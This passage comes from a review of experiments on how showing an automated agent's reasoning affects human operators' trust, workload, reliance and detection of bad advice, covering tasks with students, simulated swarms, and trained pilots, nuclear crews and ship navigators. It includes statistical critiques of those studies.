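The evidence that people read the fuller display less carefully when the agent was reliable is weaker. That claim requires reliability to affect correct rejections more with one display than with the other, and the test of this difference was not significant (p = 0.12). The 90% agent also gave inaccurate information in only 12 missions, and its plan was still right in some of them. Each participant therefore saw at most 12 bad plans from this agent, so a single decision changed their correct rejection rate by at least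 8 points. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* interprets the same results more positively, as evidence that the fuller display helped people reject bad advice from the less reliable agent.

A more reliable agent can be safer even if people check it less. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 recommendations, and 350 of the first agent's are wrong and 100 of the second's. If operators reject 76% of the first agent's bad plans and 65% of the second's, they will accept 84 bad plans from the first and 35 from the second.

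### A swarm study with more correct rejections

In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), 32 participants worked with a simulated swarm, a large group of robots that coordinate with one another. Gegoff and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study, in which the swarm's advice was 70% or 90% reliable and came with or without transparency. Higher reliability led people to accept more correct advice, but also more wrong advice, and to accept advice more often without checking it. Transparency made their reliance more accurate at both levels of reliability.

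Hussein and colleagues distinguish trust based on an agent's reliability from trust based on its transparency. Both kinds were associated with greater reliance and faster responses. But people with more reliability-based trust rejected bad advice less often, while those with more transparency-based trust rejected it more often. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, summarise this as transparency-based trust increasing correct rejections, which is too strong a claim for a correlation. People who read explanations carefully might both trust them more and catch more errors, without the trust making any difference.

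The swarm study's results may differ from those of the Recommender experiments partly because it compared transparency with no transparency. In the Recommender task, people could find every mistake with the sparse display by doing the arithmetic, so the fuller display only made this quicker. An explanation should improve correct rejections more when it gives people evidence they could not get otherwise. The swarm study was also much smaller, and its sample of 32 gives only a rough estimate of any correlation.

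### Time pressure and competing tasks

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. In the 131-student experiment, correct decisions took about 11 or 12 seconds on average, so the 12-second limit would have interrupted many people before they finished. The shorter limit made reliance on the agent less accurate and raised workload.

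The fuller display improved accuracy, trust and usability, even for people under time pressure, but they did not catch up with people who had more time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* adds that the display increased bias towards agreement, and that the gain in sensitivity came more from hits than from correct rejections.

Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023), in *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?*, gave people additional non-automated tasks while they used the Recommender. As before, sensitivity improved with the fuller display, mainly by increasing hits, and people became more inclined to agree. They report that transparency did not make up for the harm the extra tasks did to people's reliance decisions.

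Neither of these two experiments found that the fuller display lowered workload, and the one with competing tasks found no gain in speed. The savings in the 131-student experiment may therefore depend on people having only one task and enough time for it, whereas real supervisors of several vehicles often have other tasks and too little time.

### Do people see an explanation and stop checking?

A common account of these results is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice is sound, and so check it less. This account builds on theories of *supervisory monitoring*, which hold that people look at information when its expected value is worth the effort. If an agent is usually right, each check is less likely to find an error, so checking less often makes sense.

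Loft and colleagues' calculator offers the most direct evidence, because paying to use it is an observable act of checking. People used it less with the fuller display, but this could be because the display already showed the sums. They may have checked by reading the display instead, which would be consistent with their unchanged accuracy. Calculator use would be more informative on the missions where the displayed sums were wrong. People who had switched to reading the display carefully should still catch these mistakes, while people who had stopped checking would accept the advice.

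Faster decisions are just as ambiguous, since a person can save time by skipping a check or by reading a clearer chart. The 131-student experiment also counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that participants generally stopped checking, because they did not accept more bad advice with the fuller display. Some may have checked less while others used the display to check better, with the two effects cancelling out in the average.

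People seem to hold back some effort. In Loft and colleagues' experiment, participants checked more and rejected more bad advice when a wrong decision would cost them more money. So they could have caught at least some of the bad advice they accepted in low-risk missions. But Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of incentive in the first of their 2025 experiments and found no effect of risk on accuracy.

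*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested whether reminders to check would help in a similar task, as they should if the main problem were a lack of checking. When a participant's trust seemed inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of transparency. Participants may have ignored them, or they may already have been checking and missing the errors.

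*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) supports the second possibility. Attention control is the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. Participants saw no, medium or high transparency, and only those with better attention control became more accurate as transparency increased. The others may have looked at the additional information without being able to use it. This would also help explain why correct rejection rates varied so much between people in the 131-student experiment.

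The design of the display may also matter. When the advice is good, the labels, borders and bars usually agree with the map, so a quick look is enough to confirm it. When the agent has missed a condition, the participant has to notice that a symbol is absent while the rest of the display still supports the wrong vehicle. This makes it easier to confirm good advice than to find a fault, which would raise the hit rate and leave correct rejections unchanged even among people who check every time. No one has tested this directly, but a designer could try listing the conditions the agent ignored.

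The available evidence does not show how much each explanation contributes. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have skipped the additional information or read it without understanding, and suggest eye tracking or covering parts of the display until people choose to reveal them. Someone who never uncovers the faulty chart did not check it, while someone who uncovers it and still accepts the plan either failed to recognise the error or did not think it mattered.

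### When is it sensible to agree more?

A person should accept a recommendation if the odds that it is right are greater than the relative cost of being wrong. Suppose that accepting a bad plan does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If *k* is 3, the person should accept only when the plan is at least three times as likely to be right as wrong. For an agent that is right with probability *p*, the response bias that minimises the expected harm is:

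c = ln[k(1 − p)/p] / d′

In the Recommender task, either mistake meant choosing the wrong vehicle, so *k* was about 1. At 75% reliability, the best *c* was about −0.61 with the sparse display and −0.51 with the fuller one, given how well participants told good advice from bad with each. Their actual averages were −0.25 and −0.39. Participants were therefore too reluctant to agree with the advice under either display, and the fuller display brought them closer to the best policy. Their stronger bias towards agreement with the fuller display was not an error if the goal was to choose the right vehicle as often as possible.

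The best policy varies considerably with the agent's reliability and how serious the consequences of a bad plan are. The values below assume a d′ of 2.15, the average with the fuller display.

| Agent is right | Both errors equally costly | Accepting a bad plan is 10 times worse | Accepting a bad plan is 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | −0.51 | +0.56 | +1.63 |
| 90% of the time | −1.02 | +0.05 | +1.12 |
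| 99% of the time | −2.14 | −1.07 | 0.00 |

When an agent is right 75% of the time and accepting a bad plan is 10 times worse than rejecting a good one, the operator should lean clearly against agreement. They would then catch about 95% of the bad plans but also reject about 30% of the good ones. The participants' average bias of −0.39 would be dangerously lenient in that situation, even though it was slightly too strict for the experiment.

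In the bottom row, where the agent is right 99% of the time and a bad plan is 10 times worse, the operator should still lean strongly towards agreement and would accept about half of the bad plans. Rejecting more of them would mean rejecting many more good ones, because good plans are so much more common. Agreement therefore becomes dangerous only when the harm from each error is large enough to outweigh its rarity.

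In such cases, becoming less willing to agree is a poor remedy because it replaces one kind of error with the other. The operator needs to get better at recognising bad advice, and the Recommender displays have mostly failed to help with this. An organisation that relies on a human to catch an agent's rare mistakes should not assume that showing the agent's calculations will help the human catch them.

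The experiments also provide little evidence about how people handle very rare errors. Participants saw a mistake every few missions and learned after each mission whether the agent had been right. If an agent made one bad recommendation in 1,000, about four out of five people would complete 200 missions without seeing one. Those people would have no chance to practise finding its mistakes, and a researcher would need thousands of decisions from each person to measure how many errors that person caught.

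## Experiments on what information to show and when

Most of the earlier experiments compared a fixed sparse display with a fixed full one, and every display in the plan-choice tasks included a recommendation. Later experiments removed the recommendation, let operators choose the display, or had an algorithm choose it for them.

### Information without a recommendation

In the Recommender task, the agent showed its calculations and also told participants which vehicle to send. Some researchers suspect that the advice makes the calculations less useful, because a person who already has an answer has less reason to study the evidence. If so, an agent might help more by showing its evidence and letting the operator decide.

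*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 142 students and a version of the same task. The no-information group (46 students) saw the map and the weights but none of the agent's calculations. The medium group (48) also saw bar charts of the agent's final scores, and the high group (48) also saw how it had calculated them.

Every student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, in varying order. The agent recommended the right vehicle in 82.5% of missions, and its charts contained the same kinds of mistakes whether or not it gave advice. After each choice, the medium and high groups had to say whether the agent's information was accurate.

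The agent's recommendations raised the students' accuracy from 85% to 89%, even though following every recommendation would have given only 82.5%. The students and the agent evidently made many of their mistakes on different missions. The recommendations also cut the average time for a correct decision from 17.4 to 16.1 seconds, without changing workload or trust.

When the agent made recommendations, students who had extra information were right in 91% of missions, compared with about 86% for those who had none. Without recommendations, the difference was about two points at most and not significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information improved decisions only when the agent also made recommendations. This goes a little beyond their data, because the gains with and without recommendations did not differ reliably (p = 0.28). But the experiment does not support the original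 idea that people would benefit more from the information if the agent made no recommendations.

The effects on time and workload depend on which displays are compared.

| Average | No information | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 seconds | 19.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | Not compared | 2.14 | 2.57 |

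Students made faster decisions and had lower workload with the high display than with the medium one. Compared with no extra information, the medium and high displays taken together slowed decisions, mostly because of the medium display, and raised workload when students had no recommendation to work from. The claim in the paper's summary that more information led to faster decisions and lower workload is therefore true only of the first comparison.

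Students judged the accuracy of the agent's information correctly in 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that students checked the information more closely when they had no recommendation. The difference is less than one mission in 60, but the experiment may understate it. Students had to judge the information after every mission and then learned whether they had been right, so they had a reason to check it even when they had advice. An operator who isn't asked about the charts might check them much less once a recommendation appears.

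Removing the recommendation also didn't remove all guidance. When one number has 80% of the weight, the shorter bar in the chart shows which vehicle the agent would recommend. So in some missions the experiment compared explicit advice with a strong hint, and in others it compared advice with evidence that students still had to combine.

These results limit what can be concluded from the earlier experiments. The IMPACT and Recommender studies supplied a recommendation with every display, so they measured how well explanations help people use advice, not whether the same explanations would help someone decide alone. In Helldin's study of fighter pilots, the fullest display differed from the sparsest in both its suggestion and its supporting evidence, so that comparison cannot separate their effects. The same team's 2023 experiment compared medium and high displays of this kind, and its time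 savings may also partly reflect a medium display that was slow to use. That cannot fully explain such savings, because the 131-student experiment found a smaller one against a much barer display.

### Letting the operator choose

A full display takes time to read even when the decision is easy. *Adaptable transparency* lets the operator decide when to open the display. Tatasciore and colleagues also expected that people who had asked for an explanation would read it more carefully and so catch more bad advice.

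They tested this in the two 2025 experiments whose fixed-display data they pooled with data from their earlier work. In the first, students rated each mission's difficulty after the six-second preview and then chose the low or high display. In the second, they began each mission with the low display and could open the high display at any time with a button click.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
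|---|---|---|
| Missions with the high display chosen | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

Students mostly asked for more information when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of missions where they chose the high display at 5.5 out of 10 on average, and the others at 3.9. The money at stake made no significant difference. Students chose the high display in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones.

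Choosing the display did not make participants better at telling good advice from bad. Sensitivity (d′) and correct rejection rates were no higher than with either fixed display in either experiment. The hit rate was higher than with the fixed low display in both experiments (91% versus 88% in the first), but not higher than with the fixed high display, which reached 92%. As with the fixed high display, part of the increase in the first experiment came from a stronger bias towards agreement.

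Based on the hit rates, there may still be a modest case for letting people choose their display. When students in the first experiment could choose, they accepted almost as much good advice as they did with the fixed high display, although they opened the high display in only two missions out of five. They may have opened it where it helped most. Comparing missions with and without the high display cannot confirm this, because students chose it for the harder missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway.

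Choosing the display did not save time compared with either fixed display. In the first experiment, students also rated their workload higher after choosing displays for 50 missions than after 100 missions with displays chosen for them. In the second experiment, where they could click a button during the mission, workload did not reliably increase. Having to decide before every mission, after a preview, may have raised the workload in the first experiment.

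Vered, Howe and colleagues had reported a better result in another multi-vehicle simulation, in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (2020). People who could request parts of the explanation trusted the agent more than those who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and they performed as well or sometimes better. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the group that could make requests also decided faster and asked for high transparency in 68% of trials.

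The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. People who can skip parts of an explanation should be faster than people who have to click through every part. But when a fixed display shows everything at once, people can already ignore what they don't need, so adding a button helps them less.

### Letting an algorithm choose

An operator who is overloaded or too trusting may misjudge how much information to request. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) instead used an algorithm to estimate the operator's trust and workload from their behaviour and choose how much information to show.

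In one simulated task, a participant searched 15 buildings per mission, and gunmen were present half the time. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. The low-transparency display gave the recommendation and reported whether the robot had detected gunmen. The medium display added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and the high display also included seven thermal images from inside the building. The robot was right in 70% of cases.

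Akash and colleagues modelled this as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of a situation in which actions affect states that nobody can see directly.

| Part of the model | What it contains here |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Observations | Whether the person follows the recommendation, and how long they take to respond |
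| Actions | The recommendation, whether the last one was right, and the display |
| Reward | Minus the seconds lost to searching and injury, and minus the seconds taken to respond |

The algorithm controls only the display. The other two parts of each "action" are circumstances that it has to take as they come.

The researchers estimated the model's probabilities using data from 196 people recruited online, each of whom had completed one mission with each fixed display. In the fitted model, a person with high trust follows a recommendation 98% of the time, and one with low trust rejects it more than 99% of the time. Average response times are about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload.

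After each response, the algorithm updates its belief *b* about the person's state:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the new state *s′* from the old state *s* and the action *a*. The other factor then gives more weight to states that make the observed behaviour *o* likely.

Suppose the prediction gives even odds for high and low trust, and for high and low workload, and the participant then follows the robot's advice after 2.5 seconds. Because people with low trust almost never follow the advice in this model, the probability of high trust rises to 99.7%. A response this slow is about 12 times as likely under high workload as under low, so the probability of high workload rises to 92%.

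The advice proves right, and at the next building the robot recommends light armour. A search takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but a person who meets gunmen in light armour loses another 20 seconds. With a 30% chance that the robot is wrong, following its advice takes 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), while wearing heavy armour takes 7. High trust is a disadvantage here. If the robot had recommended heavy armour, trust would have been useful, because ignoring the advice and wearing light armour would have taken 17 seconds on average.

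The algorithm compares the three displays by their expected reward over this and later buildings. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that it will know the person's state exactly after the next step. The total reward is:

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

R_T is the reward for the armour decision, R_W is the reward for a quick response, and the designer chooses the weight ζ. At ζ = 0.50, a second lost to searching or injury counts the same as a second spent deciding. In this example, the algorithm picks the medium display at that weight because its danger bar can lower trust and it reduces high workload better than the other two displays. It never picks the thermal images at this weight, because lower trust would save about 2 seconds on light-armour advice but high workload adds more than 2 seconds to the average response. At ζ = 0.91, a second lost to searching or injury counts about ten times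 as much as a second spent deciding, and the algorithm tends to show the images when the estimated probability of high trust is this large.

Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the algorithm on new participants recruited online. One study, with 100 people after exclusions, compared ζ = 0.50 and ζ = 0.95 with a fixed high display. The other, with 97, compared ζ = 0.91 with fixed medium and fixed high displays.

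People made the best armour decisions with the fixed high display but responded slowly. They responded faster with the fixed low and medium displays but made worse decisions. Results for all three versions of the algorithm fell between those for the high and low displays on both measures. With the weight ζ set to 0.91, people made better decisions than with the fixed medium display but took longer. Raising ζ moved the results closer to those of the fixed high display, as intended.

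The test also does not show that tracking trust and workload helped. Showing the thermal images at randomly chosen buildings would probably also have produced results between the two extremes. To check, researchers would need to compare the algorithm with a random schedule that shows each display as often as the algorithm does.

A more basic weakness is that "trust" in the model is close to another name for reliance, since the trust state almost completely determines whether a person agrees. The model also gives the same chance of agreement whether the current advice is right or wrong. If a participant sees gunmen in a thermal image and rightly rejects a recommendation of light armour, the model's estimate of trust falls. In signal-detection terms, the model can represent a change in response bias but not a gain in sensitivity. It may therefore undervalue the images, whose main advantage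 is helping people tell which recommendations are wrong.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tried to put the trade-off between understanding and workload on a mathematical footing. The *information bottleneck* is a method for compressing a description while keeping the parts that predict something of interest. It looks for a summary *Z* that maximises:

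I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z)

*X* is the full description and *Y* is what the summary should help predict. *I* measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, so the first term measures the useful information and the second measures the summary's *complexity*. A larger β gives a simpler summary.

The researchers applied this to explaining an agent's *reward function*, the rule that scores how good each outcome is for the agent. In one task, every square of a five-by-five grid had a value, and the explanation gave squares of similar value the same colour. One colour for the whole grid conveys 0 bits, and two equally common colours convey 1 bit. More colours show the values more accurately but give people more to take in. They measured the inaccuracy as *distortion*, the average squared error in predicting a square's value from its colour.

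The researchers also made deliberately unhelpful explanations, such as colouring the grid in vertical strips when the values did not follow the columns. These were as complex as the useful ones but had much higher distortion. This let them partly separate the amount of information from its relevance, which the cumulative SAT displays do not do.

After seeing an explanation, participants ranked features by their importance to the agent, drew the best path they could find, and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. The analysis included 45 people in the grid task and 45 in a similar task with colours. Each task used two reward functions.

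The results for understanding fitted the theory better than those for workload. Participants ranked features less accurately as distortion rose under all four reward functions. The correlations were very strong in the grid task (−0.83 and −0.97) and moderate in the colour task (−0.47 and −0.40). Distortion also predicted worse paths in the grid task, but not reliably in the colour task, where participants had to apply what they had learned from one picture to another. Workload rose with complexity in all four cases, but only one correlation was significant on its own (0.53, in a grid with randomly placed values). When the researchers combined the two reward functions in each task and accounted for differences between participants, the relationship was significant in both tasks.

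Sanneman and colleagues suggest that a designer could set a maximum acceptable workload, find the corresponding explanation complexity, and then choose the explanation with the least distortion at that complexity. Because the workload correlations were weak, finding the right complexity this way is unreliable for any one person. The method also requires the agent's true reward function, which designers may not have. Participants never had to accept or reject the agent's actions, so the results cover understanding but not reliance.

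### Who bears the cost

None of these methods removed the downside of transparency. When operators choose the display, they have to judge whether a decision needs a closer look before examining it. This is easy when a mission is visibly complicated. But if the operator and the agent have both missed a rain symbol, the mission seems simpler than it is, and the operator has little reason to open the display that could reveal the mistake.

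If an algorithm decides what information to show, the operator doesn't have to, but the algorithm depends on the designer's estimates. Akash and colleagues used one set of probabilities for everyone and would need new data for each new task. Their model also treats a slow response as a sign of high workload, but a person may be slow because they are reading carefully. If the algorithm then simplifies the display, it removes information that person was using. The designer also has to decide how many seconds of extra thought are justified to avoid an injury, which can't be determined from data about participants.

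Switching displays may itself cause problems, as Tatasciore and colleagues suspect it did in their first experiment. The armour-choice model could not account for this, because its data came from missions in which the display never changed.

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the amount of information shown should vary over time, because people's attention and sense of control fluctuate and early information can anchor their later reasoning. If so, an algorithm would have to track these changes in each person from minute to minute, which is much harder than fitting average probabilities to a group.

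Better design of a fixed display can reduce decision time and workload more directly. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the high-transparency display added information to the medium-transparency one, yet students using it decided about four seconds faster and reported lower workload. The researchers attribute this to its simple symbols, which made the agent's calculations easy to follow.

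## Experiments with trained operators and physical robots

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online recruits working at simulated consoles, with Helldin's fighter pilots as an exception. Professionals know their field and have their own routines for checking equipment, so they might learn little from an agent's explanations, or they might be better than students at finding flaws in those explanations. Physical robots could also change the results, because they fail in ways that a simulation may leave out.

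### Army aviators and an agent that takes over tasks

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 qualified army pilots at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The pilots averaged about 2,590 flight hours, but the task ran on a desktop computer and only loosely resembled flying. They had to do four things at once: respond to warning lights, retune a radio when they heard their callsign, keep a moving circle on a target, and keep two fuel tanks near a set level.

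An agent could take over any of these tasks. It used a model to estimate how demanding the current combination of tasks was, took over when the estimate rose above an upper limit, and handed a task back when it fell below a lower one. The researchers set the agent to score about 80% on the tasks it performed (85% on tracking) so that it would match or slightly exceed a novice.

Each pilot completed four 10-minute blocks, one for each combination of display and handoff:

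- The *transparent* display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the agent's limits, with some control over how the agent made its choices. The *opaque* display had only a switch for each task.
- With *voluntary* handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the pilot decided. With *forced* handoff, the agent made the change and the pilot could not override it.

The panel roughly matches Level 2 of the SAT model, since it showed the agent's reason for intervening. It did not show how well the agent was performing a task.

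| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload after the block (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload during the block, from 1 to 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
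| Perception (SAGAT, from 0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (SAGAT) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (SAGAT) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Trust in the agent's performance, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Looking at the fuel task while the agent ran it | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload (p = 0.002) and reduced awareness, without reliably affecting trust. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoff as the default for demanding flights, and explanations only in training or on request. Their averages support the recommendation for voluntary handoff much better than the one for opaque displays.

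Neither workload rating differed reliably between the displays. The reported increase in workload comes from a combined test of ten measures, for which the researchers reversed the task scores so that a higher number meant more workload. The table above shows the original, unreversed scores. Only two of the ten measures differed reliably between displays. Pilots multitasked more efficiently and responded better to the warning lights with the transparent display.

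The awareness results have a similar problem. Average comprehension was lower with the transparent display than with the opaque one (0.70 versus 0.78), but average projection was more than twice as high (0.63 versus 0.29). Vogl and colleagues nevertheless describe projection as better with the opaque display. One of their analyses supports the averages, because it separates the displays using a score that decreases as projection improves, and the opaque display scores higher. Unless the conditions are mislabeled throughout, the researchers probably misread the direction of some scores.

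However, the gain in projection may have little relevance to flying, because one projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with anticipating the agent.

Voluntary handoff raised comprehension from 0.64 to 0.84 and the radio score from 44 to 69, although perception was slightly lower. Part of the gain in comprehension may come from pilots remembering their own decisions to hand off tasks, because one comprehension question was about which tasks the agent had recently taken over.

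Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the types of handoff, but pilots looked at the automated fuel task about half as much when handoff was voluntary. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. It could also be complacency, since the agent made mistakes and the researchers did not report whether pilots caught them. Pilots may also have looked at the task more under forced handoff just to check who was in charge of it.

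### Nuclear operators in a full simulator

Professional experience matters more when the task resembles the job. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant.

The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. Operators can easily overlook what this equipment is doing. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, the transparent version showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and added displays for detailed monitoring and verbal messages about the automation.

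Crews with this information responded faster to minor and major disturbances, detected more deviations from normal operation, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also rated their task as less complex. Their self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. This suggests that explaining the reasons can help professionals as well as students, although self-ratings measure only how well informed the operators felt.

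In the third experiment, an agent carried out procedures across the whole plant, including a start-up from cold. The crew monitored it and stepped in after interruptions. Two additional transparent displays showed which part of the procedure was running, any alerts, the actions to be taken, and what the agent had already done. Without these displays, operators had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings.

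These displays did not improve awareness, workload or goal achievement. Crews who had them checked system information less often and detected fewer deviations, so checking less was not a sensible way to save effort.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not keep up with both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays distracted them from the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about assuming that what works for components will also work for agents.

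The experiments do not show whether the agent or the layout caused the problem, because both changed in the third experiment. Operators in the first two experiments could see much of the automation's activity beside the component they were already watching, but in the third they had to look elsewhere for it. An experiment that showed the agent's current step next to the pump or valve it was operating would test whether a better layout restores the benefit.

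### Ship navigators

Navigators benefited from seeing an agent's reasoning but needed more time to take it in. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They did this in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity, using four displays that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

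The team's earlier review describes how a display of this kind might outline the vessels the sensors have detected, identify their types and show the risk of collision with each. It could then compare possible courses by fuel, time and safety. Before judging the proposed course, a navigator could use the display to check whether the system had missed, for example, a fishing boat.

More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, but transparency cancelled this effect for comprehension, so navigators understood the system's reasoning even in heavy traffic. These results fit the SAT model better than those of the squad robot experiments, where showing the robot's main motivator did not improve comprehension. As in those experiments, some of the improvement may just come from participants remembering what the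 display showed.

Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise care in time-critical applications. The delay may be acceptable on open water, where dangerous situations often take several minutes to develop, but it could matter in a crowded harbour.

### Helicopter crews and airline pilots

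A fuller display saved time in a helicopter task. In *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) used the SAT model to redesign an agent that helps a helicopter crew plan and carry out missions with several other vehicles. The agent adapts its help to the crew's workload, so the crew can find it hard to understand why the agent has just intervened.

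The redesigned display added symbols for the events that justified an intervention, the projected outcomes, and the uncertainty. Participants checked the agent's plans for a drone mission against constraints given earlier. With the redesigned display, they evaluated the plans faster and answered SAGAT questions about the situation more accurately.

Self-rated awareness on the SART did not improve, so these ratings alone would not have shown the benefit. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the ratings may not have improved because the SART measures confidence more than awareness.

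The experiment may not have tested professional crews, despite its setting. Van de Merwe and colleagues do not list it among the studies with expert participants, so either the participants were not experts or the paper did not describe them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a realistic task than about trained operators.

In *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design* (2018), Schmitt, Roth and colleagues reported similar gains in awareness and performance with a mission-planning agent. They could not confirm any change in trust, whereas Roth and colleagues found signs that the agent seemed more human-like. The two papers come from largely the same team and may describe the same experiment, so their agreement may not be a replication.

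The helicopter participants may have saved time because they were looking for a fault in a plan, and a symbol for the event behind the plan could show them where to look. The navigators had to understand the system's decision, and the added reasoning gave them more to read. Whether an explanation slows people down may depend less on their profession than on whether it saves them other work.

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues examined how transparency affected airline pilots' trust in a planner and their reliance on it. The planner recommends a new landing site when an aircraft cannot reach its destination. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study, in which the pilots acted as ground operators and checked the recommended diversions. The pilots checked less when the planner was more transparent.

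This resembles the third nuclear experiment and Loft and colleagues' experiment, in which students used a calculator less often when they had a fuller display. Trained professionals evidently also check less when an agent shows them more information. But the harm is clear only in the nuclear experiment, where crews also missed deviations. The airline pilots may have found what they needed in the planner's explanation and had no reason to look it up again.

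### Two people and nine physical robots

*Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with physical robots, but the operators were 18 university students working in pairs. Each pair shared nine robots and had eight minutes to move two large and four small objects to a goal area, earning two points for each large object and one for each small one.

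Each student saw the robots through a tablet's camera, with virtual objects drawn over the real ones. Students dragged a virtual object across the screen to tell the robots where to take the real one. They could also direct one robot or a group of them. If both students gave orders to the same robot, it followed the later order, so each student had good reason to track what the other was doing.

Every pair played the game once with each of four displays:

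| Display | What the tablet added |
|---|---|
| None | No information from the robots |
| Central | Each robot's task and direction, drawn over the robot, and the other student's commands |
| Peripheral | Robot and object icons, error warnings and a log of the other student's last three actions, at the edges of the screen |
| Mixed | Everything on the central and peripheral displays |

Patel and colleagues match these features to the SAT levels, but the fit is loose. For example, they place the log at Level 3, although it records what a person has done and does not predict an outcome. The experiment is more informative about where to put information and sharing it between operators than about what each level contributes.

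The displays did not significantly affect teams' scores (p = 0.135). Students improved over the four games as they got used to the noise and failures of real robots, which their training had not prepared them for. Patel and colleagues suggest that this learning hid differences between the displays. The experiment also had only nine teams, too few to rule out a worthwhile improvement.

The students' ratings did differ between displays. With the mixed display, they felt best informed about their partner's intentions and actions and reported the least effort. They understood the robots best with the central display but trusted the system most with the peripheral one. The mixed display was their overall favourite. Patel and colleagues also conclude that operators prefer the central display to the peripheral one, but only 10 of the 18 students did.

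The physical robots worked in unusually favourable surroundings. A motion-capture system tracked every robot and movable object, so the tablet had accurate positions to display. Outdoors, a robot might report that it is moving forward while its wheels spin in mud. Its Level 1 information would be wrong, and the operator would have to question the display as well as the plan. The experiments with simulated vehicles rarely tested this situation.

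Physical tests based on the SAT model appear to be scarce. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021), an overview by the model's lead author, lists work on a squad robot, a threat-detecting robot and an assistive robot for older adults. The squad robot experiments used simulations, as did the IMPACT experiments that the overview also lists. The robot exercise coach in *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* is physical, but its users do not supervise it. None of this work shows how soldiers would use a SAT display with a robot in the field.

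### Do the students' results carry over?

Chen summarises the SAT research as showing that greater transparency improves performance without significantly increasing workload. The professionals' workload ratings mostly agree, with no significant increase among the army pilots, navigators or nuclear crews, though Helldin's fighter pilots reported slightly more workload with the fullest display. The performance finding holds less consistently for professionals. In the same nuclear simulator, transparency brought clear benefits for components but worse monitoring with an agent.

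None of these experiments gave students and professionals the same task, so if navigators take longer to understand an agent and students take less time to choose a vehicle, the difference could come from the people, the display or the decision. Recruiting professionals can also add little on its own. Few of the army pilots' flying skills applied to a desktop task designed to be learnable in one session, so they may have had little advantage over students. The nuclear crews could use their knowledge of how a plant behaves, which makes their results more relevant to real control rooms.

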